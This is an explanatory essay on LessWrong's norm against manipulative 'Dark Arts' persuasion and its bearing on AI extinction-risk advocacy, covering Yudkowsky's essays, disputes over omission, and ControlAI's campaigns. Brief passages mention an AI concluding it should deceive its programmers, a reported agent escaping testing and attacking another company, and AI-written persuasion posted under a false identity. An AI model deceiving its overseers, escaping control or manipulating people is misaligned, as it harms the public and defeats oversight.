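# The LessWrong norm against "Dark Arts" persuasion and its use in AI risk communication

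## What the norm asks and where it comes from

LessWrong is a web forum for people who want to reason more accurately and study cognitive biases (predictable errors in human judgment) partly for that purpose. Its members and their wider circle call themselves the rationalist community. The forum grew out of Overcoming Bias, a blog whose main writers were the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, and Yudkowsky helped found LessWrong in early 2009. Concern about AI is older than the forum. Hanson and Yudkowsky debated the future of machine intelligence at length on the blog in late 2008, when Yudkowsky was already working on what he called Friendly AI, meaning AI whose goals are safe for humanity. Many members now think advanced AI could kill all or nearly all humans, a danger they call extinction risk.

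Anyone who believes this has a strong reason to persuade others of it soon. But LessWrong also has a norm about how to persuade. Members colloquially use "Dark Arts" to mean getting people to believe things through deception or manipulation, often by exploiting their biases, and they tend to disapprove of it even when the belief is true. Under this norm, someone who warns the public about AI should give reasons that bear on whether the danger is real, not just say whatever frightens people most. The community's writers differ considerably on how strict the norm is.

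### What the term covers

LessWrong's tag page for the Dark Arts currently defines them as methods of deceiving or manipulating "others or oneself into believing things for non-truth-seeking reasons", possibly by preying on cognitive biases.

LessWrong members use the term "Dark Arts" in three ways. It most plainly means manipulating someone else, as when a campaigner tells a legislator that an AI system has escaped from its laboratory, knowing that none has. Other members use it for self-deception. The example on the tag page comes from a 2014 post about productivity techniques that seem "incoherent, mad, and downright irrational", such as willful inconsistency and changing one's own ultimate goals. An AI advocate does something similar if she talks herself into certainty because people who are certain come across better on television. Some members reserve the term for symmetric weapons,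 which are means of persuasion that work as well for false claims as for true ones.

These uses of the term overlap but are not identical. Mournful music in an accurate film about AI deceives nobody, but it would be just as persuasive in a film full of errors. The film therefore uses a Dark Art if the term means symmetric weapons, but perhaps not if it means deception.

The phrase "non-truth-seeking reasons" is also ambiguous, because it could refer to the speaker's reasons for persuading or the audience's reasons for believing. Suppose a speaker exaggerates because she sincerely wants her audience to reach the correct view that AI is dangerous. Under the first reading, she might argue that she was serving the truth, but that defense fails under the second, because her audience now believes something because of an exaggeration. An older version of the definition points to the second reading.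 LessWrong's *Dark arts*, an entry on the forum's former wiki, defined the term as rhetoric that exploits cognitive biases to bring a person into "irrationally accepting beliefs". The entry gave sales, politics and religion as the usual places to find it and did not include self-deception.

LessWrong's revision history shows a much looser definition between the old one and the current one. It covered any technique that violates or risks violating "ordinary standards of goodness", whether moral (deceiving or coercing others) or epistemic (tampering with the accuracy of one's own beliefs for some supposed gain). An editor put a note in front of it saying "FIXME: This definition is wrong". The definition would have included ordinary theft, which nobody would call a Dark Art. The replacement returned to deception and manipulation but still included deceiving or manipulating oneself. It described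 the reasons for belief as "bad, i.e., non-truth-seeking" until another edit removed "bad" as an unnecessary claim.

LessWrong's *Dark Arts* tag page defines the term but forbids nothing, and the posts members have filed under it don't form a consistent set of rules. They include warnings and case studies in self-defense, but also a lesson in using presuppositions and a post called "Rhetoric for the Good". *The Dark Arts* (faul_sname, 2012) introduces beginners to methods ranging from "relatively harmless or even helpful techniques to truly dangerous ones", with a seller of solar panels as the running example.

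The page also notes that a frightening story about AI can itself be a means of persuasion. Its last paragraph describes a future in which persuasion technology approaches mind control, concedes that this is "a rather paranoiac and dystopian scenario", and adds that serious discussion of it "has persuasive potential in itself". Such discussion could, for instance, help direct research funding toward Friendly AI and away from neuroscience or ordinary AI. The old wiki entry already contained the same remark. Neither version recommends using the scenario this way or objects to it.

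### The essays behind the norm

The evidence for the disapproval is in essays, and in how members use those essays against each other. The argument about selective evidence came first. *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* (Yudkowsky, 2007) imagines a "clever arguer" whose job is to sell you a box that may or may not contain a diamond. The law forbids him to lie but lets him leave things out. He tells you, truthfully, that the box has a blue stamp and that boxes with diamonds are more likely to have blue stamps than empty ones are. With enough such signs to choose from, he could apparently make you believe anything he liked.

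Yudkowsky's solution was to treat the speaker's choice of what to report as part of the evidence. Suppose a coin lands heads either two-thirds or one-third of the time, and you initially think the two equally likely. Someone tosses it ten times and tells you that the fourth, sixth and ninth tosses came up heads. If she decided to report those three tosses before seeing any of them, each head doubles the odds that the coin favors heads, and you should be about 89% confident that it does. If she reports every head and no tails, you can infer from the same statement that the other seven tosses were tails, and your confidence should fall to about 6%.

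A listener often doesn't know which practice the speaker follows. A campaigner who describes every alarming AI experiment and leaves out the reassuring ones says nothing false, but misleads anyone who takes the list for a fair sample. People dispute whether this amounts to lying. In *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, Yudkowsky also cautioned listeners against using this point to dismiss every unwelcome argument as filtered, since the uncomfortable facts in it are still facts. Someone skeptical of AI risk can't dismiss a real experiment just because an activist brought it up.

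The case against lying for good ends followed in October 2008, when Yudkowsky (2008) proposed in *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)* that people run on "corrupted hardware". He suggested that evolution has shaped humans to believe sincerely that they are seizing power for the good of the tribe, and then to use it for themselves. If so, feeling that a transgression would benefit everyone isn't much evidence that it would. This leads to a rule that looks paradoxical: for the good of the tribe, do not cheat to seize power, even when doing so would benefit the tribe. Yudkowsky still considered this consequentialism, one level up, because the case for the rule rests on what happens when humans reason without it.

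That essay was about power and murder. Six days later, Yudkowsky's *Ethical Injunctions* (2008) extended the reasoning to belief, using the example of an unfinished AI that concludes it ought to fool its programmers. The programmers would want it to shut down instead of acting on that conclusion, which more probably comes from a fault in its goals than from a discovery about what is right. Yudkowsky's similar rule for humans is that they should never deceive themselves or "offer a reason to believe other than probable truth", because however clever their case for doing so, they are more likely to have made a mistake than to have found a lasting benefit. He allowed that some people have been better off with false beliefs, but it is hard to know which false beliefs will help.

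He was responding to people who had urged him to lie about the Singularity (roughly, the point at which machine intelligence surpasses human intelligence) to win more support. They had not considered, he wrote, that their own judgment might be corrupt, or that a liar must protect the lie from every truth, and every method of finding truths, that could expose it. The norm therefore applied to AI risk from the beginning.

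The essay makes a weaker case, though, about persuading others than about fooling oneself. Yudkowsky called self-deception a much worse bet than lying, since a liar at least knows the truth and can guess at the penalty. He offered principles and his own experience of being saved by his scruples, but no count of how often well-meant lies have worked. He was also unsure whether he could endorse an injunction that would bind in every possible situation, which leaves some room for argument about exceptions.

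In a later discussion thread, *[SEQ RERUN] Protected From Myself*, one member filled part of this gap with a reason that directly concerns other people. The member argued that what you believe now is probably wrong somewhere, and if you lied to persuade people of it, the evidence that eventually changes your mind may not change theirs. For example, an advocate who invents a date for the arrival of dangerous AI can revise her private estimate when the facts change, but her audience can't do the same because it never had the reasons behind the date. The same member proposed wording the lesson as a rule against lying "or other black arts", which puts Yudkowsky's point in the forum's vocabulary for persuasion in general.

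People still cite the 2008 essays when they argue over conduct. Posts that link to *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)* include several from November 2022 about the collapse of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had promised his fortune to good causes; a 2023 critique of campaigning for a pause in AI development; and a November 2025 post on how to be convincing about the existential threat from AI. Suspicion also helps enforce the norm. One member advised assuming that anyone who recommends the Dark Arts to you is already practicing them on you.

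### Symmetric and asymmetric weapons

Scott Alexander later introduced the idea of symmetry in *Guided By The Beauty Of Our Weapons* (2017), a reply to two journalists who had lost faith in plain argument after the Brexit vote and the election of Donald Trump. One recommended engaging documentaries, and the other recommended rhetoric and emotional appeal. Alexander replied that the other side can make documentaries too. Health officials can film a smoker who got lung cancer, and a tobacco company can film a man whose cancer came from asbestos. If both hire good filmmakers, he assumed, both films will convince, whatever the facts are. He called open argument an asymmetric weapon because, under good conditions, it works better for people who are right. People who rely on anything else, he wrote, can at most "win by coincidence".

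Suppose you give a claim about AI a 20% chance of being true, and then learn that a colleague heard the case for it and was persuaded. Out of a hundred claims like this one, 20 would be true and 80 false. If the method of persuasion works on 60% of people whether a claim is true or false, your colleague would accept 12 of the true claims and 48 of the false ones. Twelve out of 60 is 20%, so you have learned nothing about whether the claim is true. If the method instead persuades 60% of people when a claim is true but only 20% when it is false, your colleague would accept 12 true claims and 16 false ones, and the chance that this one is true rises to 12 in 28, or about 43%.

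In general, you multiply your odds by the ratio of the two persuasion rates. Here the odds start at 1 to 4 and the ratio is 3, which gives 3 to 4. The ratio can also be below one. LessWrong's *Asymmetric Weapons* entry includes a warning from a member, Davis Kingsley, that some methods favor the wrong side. If a method persuades 20% of people when a claim is true and 60% when it is false, your colleague's conversion should lower your estimate from 20% to about 8%.

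Perfect symmetry is probably rare. dkl9 (2023), in *Clever arguers give weak evidence, not zero*, points out that arguing convincingly for something false takes work, and that for many false claims an arguer with ordinary resources can't do it. So even a hired advocate's success is usually a little evidence that the claim is true.

An AI campaigner might say that this arithmetic gives her no reason to care. If she is right about the danger, she persuades 60% of her audience by either method. The harm falls on third parties who use other people's opinions as a guide, such as a legislator looking at a poll that shows widespread fear of AI. If symmetric methods produced the fear, the poll is worthless as evidence about AI, even if the danger is real. The campaigner may also be harmed. In the same thread on *[SEQ RERUN] Protected From Myself*, a member noted that the opinions of people you have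 misled may later become the evidence that convinces you.

Alexander thought you should still use symmetric weapons, if only because your opponents will, so long as you don't mistake them for a long-term solution. He also admitted that the ideal conditions for debate, in which everyone is charitable, intelligent and wise, may never occur. His norm is more permissive than Yudkowsky's. It allows, as a stopgap, an accurate advertisement about AI that shows a frightened child. That advertisement is hard to reconcile with Yudkowsky's rule against offering any reason to believe a claim other than that it is probably true, because the child's face is not evidence about AI.

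### The objection to the label

Some members object to the name itself. They say that calling a technique a Dark Art condemns it before anyone has argued against it, and that the label is itself a Dark Art because it condemns through associations with evil. They also say that it groups together lies, exaggeration and advertising, which English already has words for, and discredits them all by pointing to the worst cases. The tag page supports the complaint that the term is too broad, since it discusses PowerPoint slides and specialist vocabulary as aids to the Dark Arts. If those count, most policy briefings on AI are suspect too.

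One member conceded that the label is probably a Dark Art but defended it. He said you can openly explain how it works without spoiling its effect, which you can't do with a lie. He also thought that people deceive each other more than is good for them, so a nudge toward less deception is an improvement on average, though he admitted he had no proof.

The first half of that reply seems right about deception, but it doesn't address symmetry, because the phrase "Dark Arts" discredits a harmless technique as easily as a harmful one. Removing "bad" from the definition doesn't help much while "Dark" stays in the name. Critics of AI messaging do better to name the false belief a message produces or the bias it exploits, which gives its writer something specific to answer.

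## Deciding which beliefs to disclose

Suppose an advocate has half an hour with a legislator and thinks AI will probably kill everyone unless companies stop building more powerful systems. She can say so, raise a lesser but more palatable concern, such as terrorists using AI to design a bioweapon, or ask for a policy she considers second best, such as compulsory safety tests. She could make any of these choices without saying anything false, so the norm against Dark Arts limits her choice only if people can deceive by leaving things out.

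### Whether hiding a belief is lying

In *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy* (2023), Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour argued that anyone who hides a belief "in ways that predictably leads people to believe false things" is lying, whatever they intend. This is usually called a lie of omission. Leahy and Alfour, who ran the AI company Conjecture, had discussed halting AI development with investors, politicians and safety researchers. They kept hearing that a halt would be good but won't happen, so it makes sense to push for something feasible. By this reasoning, anyone who asks for a halt steps outside the Overton window (the range of claims and policies that people can voice in politics without seeming extreme) and loses credibility on the feasible proposal too. These people therefore avoided false statements but didn't say publicly that they thought a halt would be good.

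Their main example was responsible scaling policies, company commitments that tie further AI development to safety measures. ARC, AI safety researcher Paul Christiano's research group, had promoted such policies as a "pragmatic middle ground" between a moratorium and doing nothing. Leahy and Alfour said that many people who praised the policies in public believed in private that a saner world would already have stopped, and that carrying on had more than a 10% chance of killing everyone. As a result, listeners told the two that they were in a minority and that most safety experts saw an acceptable way to continue. This resembles Yudkowsky's coin-toss example, because even if the endorsements were all sincere, an audience that hears only endorsements will misjudge what the experts think.

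They also argued that silence harms other advocates, because each expert who keeps quiet makes those who speak up look more extreme. They told their readers, "YOU ARE the Overton window." They conceded that people who start speaking openly will face personal consequences at first, but expected coordinated honesty to give humanity more time than any scaling policy would.

The post accused Christiano of "the loudest silence" and invited him to prove it wrong. He answered in the comments that he had never hidden his views. He often said that the risk of catastrophe would be lower if the world could agree to build AI later and more slowly, though he usually added that this looked costly and politically difficult.

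Ryan Greenblatt, another safety researcher, thought Leahy and Alfour were attributing a belief to people who didn't hold it. He said a pause in training larger models might achieve little if chips and algorithms kept improving, and that an adequate pause would be more like asking the chip companies Nvidia and TSMC to mostly shut down. He also thought that well-designed scaling policies enforced by a regulator could bring the risk below 5%. Someone who thinks this can praise scaling policies without hiding anything. But Greenblatt agreed that safety organizations should state clearly how large they think the risk is and what policy they would ideally want.

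Leahy and Alfour also posted the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, where the most popular reply objected to the word "lie". The commenter said that people don't normally use the word for hiding a belief, and that the post had defined its terms so that its opponents had to defend something that sounded terrible. Members make much the same complaint about the phrase "Dark Arts". The commenter also argued that backing a second-best policy isn't dishonest. Someone who wants a $20 minimum wage can campaign for $15 because it is more likely to pass, as long as she doesn't misrepresent her preference for $20 elsewhere.

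Both points seem right, but they leave much of the argument unrefuted. Even if you replace "lie" with "mislead", as the commenter suggested, it still matters whether the public got a false picture of expert opinion. Another participant complained that the discussion of wording was crowding out that question.

On LessWrong, Daniel Filan pointed out a different fault in the essay's definition. If he takes iron supplements once a week and doesn't mention it, people will predictably assume that he doesn't take them, yet nobody would call him a liar. Filan appealed to the philosopher Paul Grice, who studied what listeners infer when they assume a speaker is being cooperative. On this view, an omission misleads when the listener would have expected to hear the fact if it were true. People don't expect to hear about iron supplements, but a legislator who asks an advocate what worries her about AI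 expects her to say so if she thinks it may kill everyone.

Joe Collman, another commenter, argued that the essay was itself predictably misleading by Leahy and Alfour's own test. It had accused people of "lying for personal gain", which suggests selfishness, when many of them wanted influence in order to reduce the danger.

Their allies also had something to disclose. At about the same time, an anonymous campaign called Control AI drove a truck around London's Parliament Square showing a video of Christiano giving a 50% chance of doom. Eric Neyman, who worked for Christiano, asked Leahy and Alfour whether they were connected to it. The campaign's website later named Andrea Miotti, who also worked at Conjecture, as its director.

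### Omissions, direct questions and tone

Eli Tyre described the ordinary practice in the same LessWrong thread, drawing on conversations with AI policy workers while evaluating grants. He thought many of them said true things but left out beliefs that would sound too strange. They might argue for regulation because AI could help someone make a bioweapon, which they did believe, without mentioning that AI itself might take over. Tyre wouldn't necessarily call this lying, but he would if someone asked them directly about an AI takeover and they implied that the risk was lower than they privately thought. He guessed that many would do this, but had no specific evidence.

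Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, offered a possible case. At a US Senate hearing, a senator asked about apocalyptic risks from AI, and Jason Matheny, head of the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute, answered that he didn't know. Arthur Conmy thought the question was about when the danger might arrive, which would make the answer reasonable. Ben Pace pointed out that the two witnesses before Matheny had both played down apocalyptic risks, so a worried expert had an obvious chance to disagree. Pace called the answer hiding rather than lying, and Conmy largely came to agree. None of them knew what Matheny privately believed. Tyre suggested that a worried witness could have said that forecasting is very difficult but that, as a best guess, the concerns are credible.

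Members sometimes use "deep honesty" for a higher standard than avoiding false statements. It means telling people what you think, rather than choosing true statements for the effect they will have.

In *Integrity in AI Governance and Advocacy* (2023), Habryka continued the discussion with Olivia Jimenez, who had worked at Conjecture before moving to Washington. Jimenez had once agreed with Leahy and Alfour but had become more sympathetic to people who work with government. She had heard secondhand that a congressional office took someone less seriously after that person brought up extinction. She also found that AI takeover took a long time to explain and was many steps removed from the policies she was recommending. She was often tempted to mention it briefly and move on to misuse by terrorists or foreign adversaries, which was a real concern and easier to follow.

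She thought this could mislead people about what the speaker considers most important and, through tone, about how worried the speaker is. A typical statement is that AI has immense potential and immense risks, and that policy should balance innovation with safety. Jimenez wouldn't call that a lie, but "it doesn't sound like someone who thinks we all might die". A legislator may come away thinking that AI needs ordinary regulation, when the speaker thinks it needs an emergency response. Jimenez didn't conclude that advocates should always sound alarmed, since people who sound grave are sometimes ridiculed and dismissed.

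Habryka objected to policy workers who asked others to conceal their ties to effective altruism, the movement that funds and staffs much AI safety work. He didn't blame people for failing to explain extinction risk to listeners who had no background in it. He also accepted hiding the truth from people who would do something quite unreasonable with it, as dissidents do under a dictatorship. But he thought the movement could no longer use that defense after the exchange FTX, run by one of its largest donors, turned out to be a fraud. He also feared that officials who discovered a hidden network would stop trusting anyone who might belong to it. Jimenez settled on a milder rule that people needn't volunteer their associations, but should be honest about them if asked and shouldn't ask their friends to play them down.

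### The case for stating the real concern

Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on extinction risk, argued in 2025 that palatable concerns don't have the advantage people expect of them. MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* describes a dinner with an elected official at which Soares urged the other guests to speak their minds. The boldest concern they raised was that future AIs might help Iran make nuclear material. The official replied with what he or she said were much bigger worries, including that superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans) would wipe out humanity, perhaps starting within three years.

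Soares believed that listeners would treat the idea that AI will kill everyone as shameful if the speaker acted ashamed of it, and would be more likely to see an obvious and serious threat if the speaker treated it as one. An advocate who mumbles an apology before mentioning extinction therefore learns little from a bad reception. Soares used "courage" to mean naming the real problem plainly, which an advocate can do while being polite and telling a senator that he doesn't have to agree.

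His other evidence was the response to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Yudkowsky. The two asked about seven national security professionals for endorsements, and five gave strong praise and one a qualified statement. Soares acknowledged that this evidence was selective. Few of the celebrities they emailed without an introduction replied, and most elected officials declined to comment, including some who praised the book in private. So the endorsements are good evidence that some serious people will say such things publicly, but weak evidence that a typical legislator would.

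A dispute over a California bill shows how hard it is to learn from real cases. *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story* explains that the bill would have made AI companies take some steps to prevent AI-caused catastrophes. The legislature passed it, but the governor vetoed it in 2024. Soares had advised the bill's drafters to talk much more explicitly about extinction and to give the bill real force. One of them took the veto as proof against this advice, since even the mild version had been slightly too controversial. Soares thought the mildness had made people suspicious. He argued that politicians had treated the bill as ordinary interference in a young industry, and that nobody who really expected everyone to die would ask for annual reports. He admitted that he couldn't tell from the veto which explanation was right, since it fitted both.

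In the comments on his essay, a critic argued that a more restrictive bill would have been easier to attack and less likely to pass. The AI companies and investors who lobbied against the weaker bill were unlikely to support a stronger one. The critic also thought that opinion in Washington had shifted almost entirely because AI had become more capable, not because advocates had become braver.

Soares answered that he had wanted a different bill, built around the extinction threat, rather than the same bill with a few more restrictions. As he remembered it, he had told the drafters that such a bill would be less likely to pass but would do more good for the public conversation, and would matter much more if it did pass. He acknowledged that this memory might be hindsight. The tradeoff depends on numbers that nobody has. For example, if the mild bill had a 40% chance of becoming law and the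 strong one 10%, the strong one would need to do four times as much good to match the mild one, counting only what each would achieve as law.

People can also follow Soares's advice without sharing his conclusion. One commenter put the risk nearer 25% and thought that a badly organized halt could make things worse. That person couldn't honestly tell the public that AI development "is ridiculous and should stop" without saying what kind of stop they meant. Another replied that many people with this view do wish development would stop, but tell outsiders only that stopping is naive. To be candid, they would have to tell outsiders about the wish as well as the objection.

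### Whether candor works better

The largest body of evidence comes from ControlAI, the group behind the truck. It now has named staff and briefs lawmakers directly about extinction risk, after earlier campaigns on other subjects, including deepfakes. Alfour, who devised its current strategy, reported in February 2026 that it had briefed more than 150 UK lawmakers in just over a year and that 112 supported its campaign. He wrote that experts had been wrong to warn that politicians wouldn't be receptive to talk of extinction. He called the community's habit of finding respectable reasons to work on something else "the Spectre".

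A critic counted only 35 of the House of Commons' 650 members among the 112 lawmakers. The rest sat in the House of Lords or in the Welsh, Scottish and Northern Irish legislatures. The critic looked up five of the MPs and found only one, Ben Lake, speaking about superintelligence. Alfour replied that he had been refuting the claim that lawmakers wouldn't listen, not measuring ControlAI's impact. The critic said Alfour had gone further by treating people who chose more cautious work as avoiding the obviously better option.

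The figures support the narrower claim, since lawmakers did listen and many signed. But ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* asks less of them than the briefings might suggest, because a lawmaker could sign it without expecting extinction or wanting a halt. It says that superintelligent AI "would compromise national and global security" and asks the government to keep its promise of binding regulation. It mentions extinction only when reporting what scientists and company heads have said.

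*How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, published in May 2026 by lgonza and a co-author, gave more detailed numbers. Both writers disclosed that they belonged to a group that works with ControlAI. By then ControlAI had 125 supporters, 93 of them at Westminster, split almost equally between the two houses. About 48.5% of lawmakers who weren't already supporters signed after a meeting. Dividing 112 supporters by 150 briefings gives about three-quarters, but that overstates the rate because some supporters signed without a meeting.

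Even that rate doesn't show that candor works better than caution, because nobody knows how many of the same lawmakers would have signed after a cautious briefing. Candor helped a great deal if that figure is 30%, but reduced support for ControlAI if it is 60%. The lawmakers who agreed to meet may also have been unusually open to the subject. A fair test would randomly assign lawmakers to hear about extinction or a palatable concern, then ask both groups to sign the same statement. With 80 lawmakers in each group, which would take roughly all of ControlAI's meetings, the signing rates would have to differ by about 15 percentage points for the difference to be distinguishable from chance.

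lgonza's article did compare ControlAI with eight other British campaigns. Zero Hour, a climate campaign, had recruited 246 parliamentarians in about five and a half years, and the People's Pledge, which wanted a referendum on the European Union, had recruited 87 MPs in about a year. ControlAI was fast by these standards, especially with only about three people briefing UK lawmakers. But none of the eight campaigned on AI with a more cautious message, so the comparison is mostly about how quickly different causes gain support.

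Some supporters have since taken the issue up in Parliament. In March 2026 Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, and his allies proposed an amendment that would let the government shut down AI systems in an emergency. In September Sobel introduced a bill, drafted by ControlAI, to ban superintelligence (Pinsent Masons, *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*). More than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister to back it, but the government refused (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*), and bills of this kind rarely become law. Lake was due to lead the first debate in the Commons chamber on regulating advanced AI on November 19 (Davies, 2026, *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI*). ControlAI takes the same approach in Canada, where Ishual (2026, *You (yes You) might secretly be really good at xrisk advocacy!*) counted over 135 lawmakers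 briefed and over 40 public supporters.

This answers part of the February criticism, since at least two MPs have now put real work into the issue. But AI was also making news by then. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that an agent it was testing had escaped and attacked another company (Ahmed, *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*, 2026). The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) also cites such incidents, and Lake mentioned them when explaining why he wanted the debate. Sobel's amendment came before the OpenAI escape, so that incident can't explain all of the MPs' activity, but nobody can say how much of the later activity would have happened without the briefings.

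### What to say, and when

The evidence doesn't settle which approach wins more support, so an advocate has to decide mainly by asking what people will believe if she leaves something out. She may omit anything her listener wouldn't expect to hear. She doesn't owe a legislator a theory of how AI would take over or her exact probability of extinction, and she can brief him only on bioweapons if she really is worried about them. But if she presents bioweapons as the reason she came, he will misunderstand her motives. She can prevent this by saying in one sentence that her greatest fear is losing control of AI and that today's proposal deals with something else.

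If he asks how bad things could get, she should give him the answer she would give a friend, including her doubts. She can say "I don't know" if she has no view, but not if she privately thinks the risk is 30%. She can also decline to answer, so that he at least knows she is holding something back. Jimenez's rule about associations applies here. She can leave them unmentioned, but must not deny them or get others to deny them.

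Someone who supports a second-best proposal should also state her first preference if the audience would otherwise take her support to mean that the proposal is enough. A leaflet for a $15 minimum wage doesn't imply that $20 would be too much. The praise for scaling policies was riskier, because listeners were weighing those policies against a halt and took the praise as expert opinion that a halt was unnecessary. Anyone who praised the policies but would have preferred a halt should have said so at the same time. Richard Ngo suggested the wording "ideally, we'd stop all AI progress", which is short enough for a television interview, although another member thought "ideally" made a halt sound unachievable. Someone who shares Greenblatt's view of scaling policies can recommend them without mentioning a halt, and shouldn't claim to want one just to seem candid.

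## Checking whether a message persuades fairly

Even if an advocate hides none of her beliefs and tells a legislator that AI could kill everyone, she can still mislead him through her choice of words, examples and statistics. Members of LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum have suggested several tests she could try on a draft. Most come from passing comments, and one commenter warned that his test might not hold up under detailed examination.

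### Four tests

The symmetry test is to ask whether a technique would work equally well if the claim were false. One LessWrong member applied it to a list of proposed demonstrations of how alien language models are. The list included a version of GPT-4 retrained to take commands literally, and assistants that suddenly switched personality. The critic objected that four of the five ideas portrayed models as stranger than they are. An ordinary model, asked how to get your parent out of a burning building, interprets the request as getting them out safely. A rigged demonstration would be just as frightening if real models were harmless, so the critic suggested showing things that models actually did badly, such as counting letters. The person who proposed the list agreed that the literal-minded GPT-4 was too artificial, but still wanted people to know about rare failures that do happen.

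Real failures can mislead too, if the speaker shows one failure and leaves out a thousand successes. So she has to apply the test to how she chose her examples as well as to the examples themselves. She also can't apply it too strictly, or it would rule out clear writing, which helps liars as well.

A member whose organization explains AI to policymakers uses a different check. Almost every day, this person takes an argument against AI and asks whether the same argument, made against social media, would have made shutting it down seem imperative. Suppose a leaflet says that AI companies are chasing profit and that nobody voted for their products. Both points were also true of social media companies. Someone who wouldn't have closed Facebook for those reasons is probably accepting them now because she likes the conclusion. But this test doesn't catch false claims. An invented report of an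 AI seizing a power station would pass, since most people would want to shut down any technology that did that. The test also does little for someone who would happily have banned social media. She would need to try it on a technology she likes.

Another commenter's rule was to avoid deceiving people, look for an outcome that is good for both sides, and ask, "Would the subject feel socially ripped-off?" An experiment on Reddit clearly failed this test. From November 2024 to March 2025, a University of Zurich team posted AI-written replies on r/changemyview, a forum where people debate each other's opinions, to test whether they changed anyone's mind. The team used dozens of accounts and didn't tell the forum. The programmer Simon Willison pointed out that one account claimed to be a centrist with a Hispanic wife. The researchers had checked the replies for harmful content before posting them,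 but still allowed this invented identity.

The weakness of this rule is that the speaker has to guess how the listener would feel, and she wants to believe the listener wouldn't mind. People who end up agreeing with her may also forgive methods that others would resent. She would learn more by explaining her methods to someone who heard the message and rejected it.

The last test is whether the speaker wants to inform people or control what they conclude. It came up when one member said that the prospect of advanced AI makes stopping global warming much less valuable than it seems, but was willing never to say so in public because many people would respond by dismissing advanced AI. Another member called this marketing. Leaving out whatever makes an audience resist would work just as well for selling Coke to loyal Pepsi drinkers.

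The first member replied that withholding arguments that make people reason badly is different from withholding arguments that would give them a good reason to disagree. A third participant applied a similar distinction to policy, saying that it is reasonable to worry about being misheard, but that advocates should admit a proposal's real drawbacks and explain why they think it is worth it anyway. An advocate who doesn't mention the drawbacks of halting AI because a legislator would correctly count them against the proposal is trying to control the legislator's conclusion.

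I find that version the most useful of the four because she can ask it about each thing she leaves out.

The participants disagreed about how the standard should depend on the audience. The member who objected to marketing was more willing to work around one person's biases in conversation than in writing for the public, where many readers know things the writer doesn't. The third participant was stricter in private, because silence there looks more like agreement and because two people talking have time to clear up misunderstandings. A half-hour meeting with a legislator leaves time to do that.

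### ControlAI's deepfakes campaign

Before ControlAI began briefing lawmakers about extinction risk from AI, it campaigned against deepfakes, which are AI-generated voices, images or videos that are made without the subject's consent and that people could mistake for real. ControlAI's *Campaign against Deepfakes* reports that the campaign ran from December 2023 to June 2024 and was supported by 64 UK legislators and a coalition of organizations, mostly from outside the field of AI risk.

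In 2026 Oliver Habryka called the campaign misleading. He said it exaggerated the problem, cited "extremely cherry-picked statistics" and relied on vibes instead of arguments. He also guessed that ControlAI had acted in bad faith. He doubted that its staff thought deepfakes were so bad, and suspected they mainly wanted to slow AI down. Alfour replied that the page was for the public, so it wasn't in "LessWrong English", and that anyone who wanted the arguments should read the linked report.

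The charge about missing arguments is the easiest to check. ControlAI's campaign page consists of short assertions, such as that deepfakes can steal your identity and that anyone can make one from a single photo or ten seconds of speech. These are reasons to worry, but they don't explain why a ban is the right response. *Combatting deepfakes*, a ControlAI policy paper (Miotti and Wasil, 2024), does explain it. It argues that punishing users isn't enough, because a few companies build the models but billions of people can use them, and nobody can recall software that people have already downloaded. The law should therefore also hold developers, distributors and cloud companies liable if they don't take reasonable precautions. The paper also answers objections about free speech and existing laws. Alfour was right that ControlAI had arguments, though few of them appear on the campaign page.

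Habryka's complaint about statistics is stronger. According to ControlAI's policy page, sexual deepfakes increased by over 400% between 2022 and 2023, and deepfake fraud by 3,000%. Miotti and Wasil cite Home Security Heroes, a consumer security website, and Onfido, which sells identity checks and so benefits when businesses worry about fraud. An increase of 3,000% could be a rise from 10 cases to 310 or from 10,000 to 310,000, and neither the page nor the paper gives the counts. Almost any new problem grows by a large percentage at first, whether or not it becomes serious, so these percentages do badly on the symmetry test. They don't prove cherry-picking, though, because that depends on which figures ControlAI saw and left out.

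The campaign page also says it is "simply impossible" to make watermarks (hidden signals that identify AI-generated images) that AI can't easily remove. The Harvard researchers quoted in the policy paper were more careful, writing that watermarks "will likely not be able to resist attacks from a determined adversary". Writing for the public doesn't excuse the difference, because "people who try hard enough can probably remove them" is just as easy to understand.

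It is harder to tell whether the campaign exaggerated the overall danger. The paper describes real harm, including sexual deepfakes of more than 30 girls at a New Jersey high school and a scam using over 100 fake videos of Rishi Sunak, which may have reached 400,000 people. But it doesn't estimate what its proposals would cost. Habryka thought the costs of substantially regulating AI because of deepfakes would, without extinction risk, obviously outweigh the benefits. He hadn't yet made the case for this, and Alfour invited him to.

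The social media test gives a mixed result. Miotti and Wasil compare their proposal to the rules that require banks to check customers for money laundering, and someone who supports those rules can consistently want similar ones for cloud companies. But photo-editing software can also produce fakes, and someone who wouldn't hold its makers liable needs to explain why AI is different. The paper's best answer is that AI lets people with no skill make convincing fakes in seconds.

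Public documents show what ControlAI told people, though not what its staff privately cared about. Neither the campaign page nor ControlAI's statement for legislators mentions extinction, and the statement describes most AI-generated media as "beneficial and innocuous". The policy paper alludes to extinction in its conclusion, which presents deepfakes as an opportunity to build safeguards against later threats from AI and cites an earlier paper on extinction risks by the same authors. In *The Spectre haunting the AI Safety Community* (2026), Alfour wrote that ControlAI had started with short campaigns, including this one, "to get things going funding-wise". This funding motive differs from the one Habryka suspected and is compatible with sincere concern about deepfakes, but a legislator might still have wanted to know that the group had a larger worry.

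Two legislators who signed the deepfakes statement, Ben Lake and Alex Sobel, later took up superintelligence in Parliament, so they evidently didn't feel cheated enough to avoid ControlAI's next cause. They are weak evidence about the other 62, because any who did feel cheated would probably have stayed away. Their support also complicates the case for candor, since ControlAI's franker message reached at least two MPs who had already backed the group on an easier subject.

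### Short messages for a mass audience

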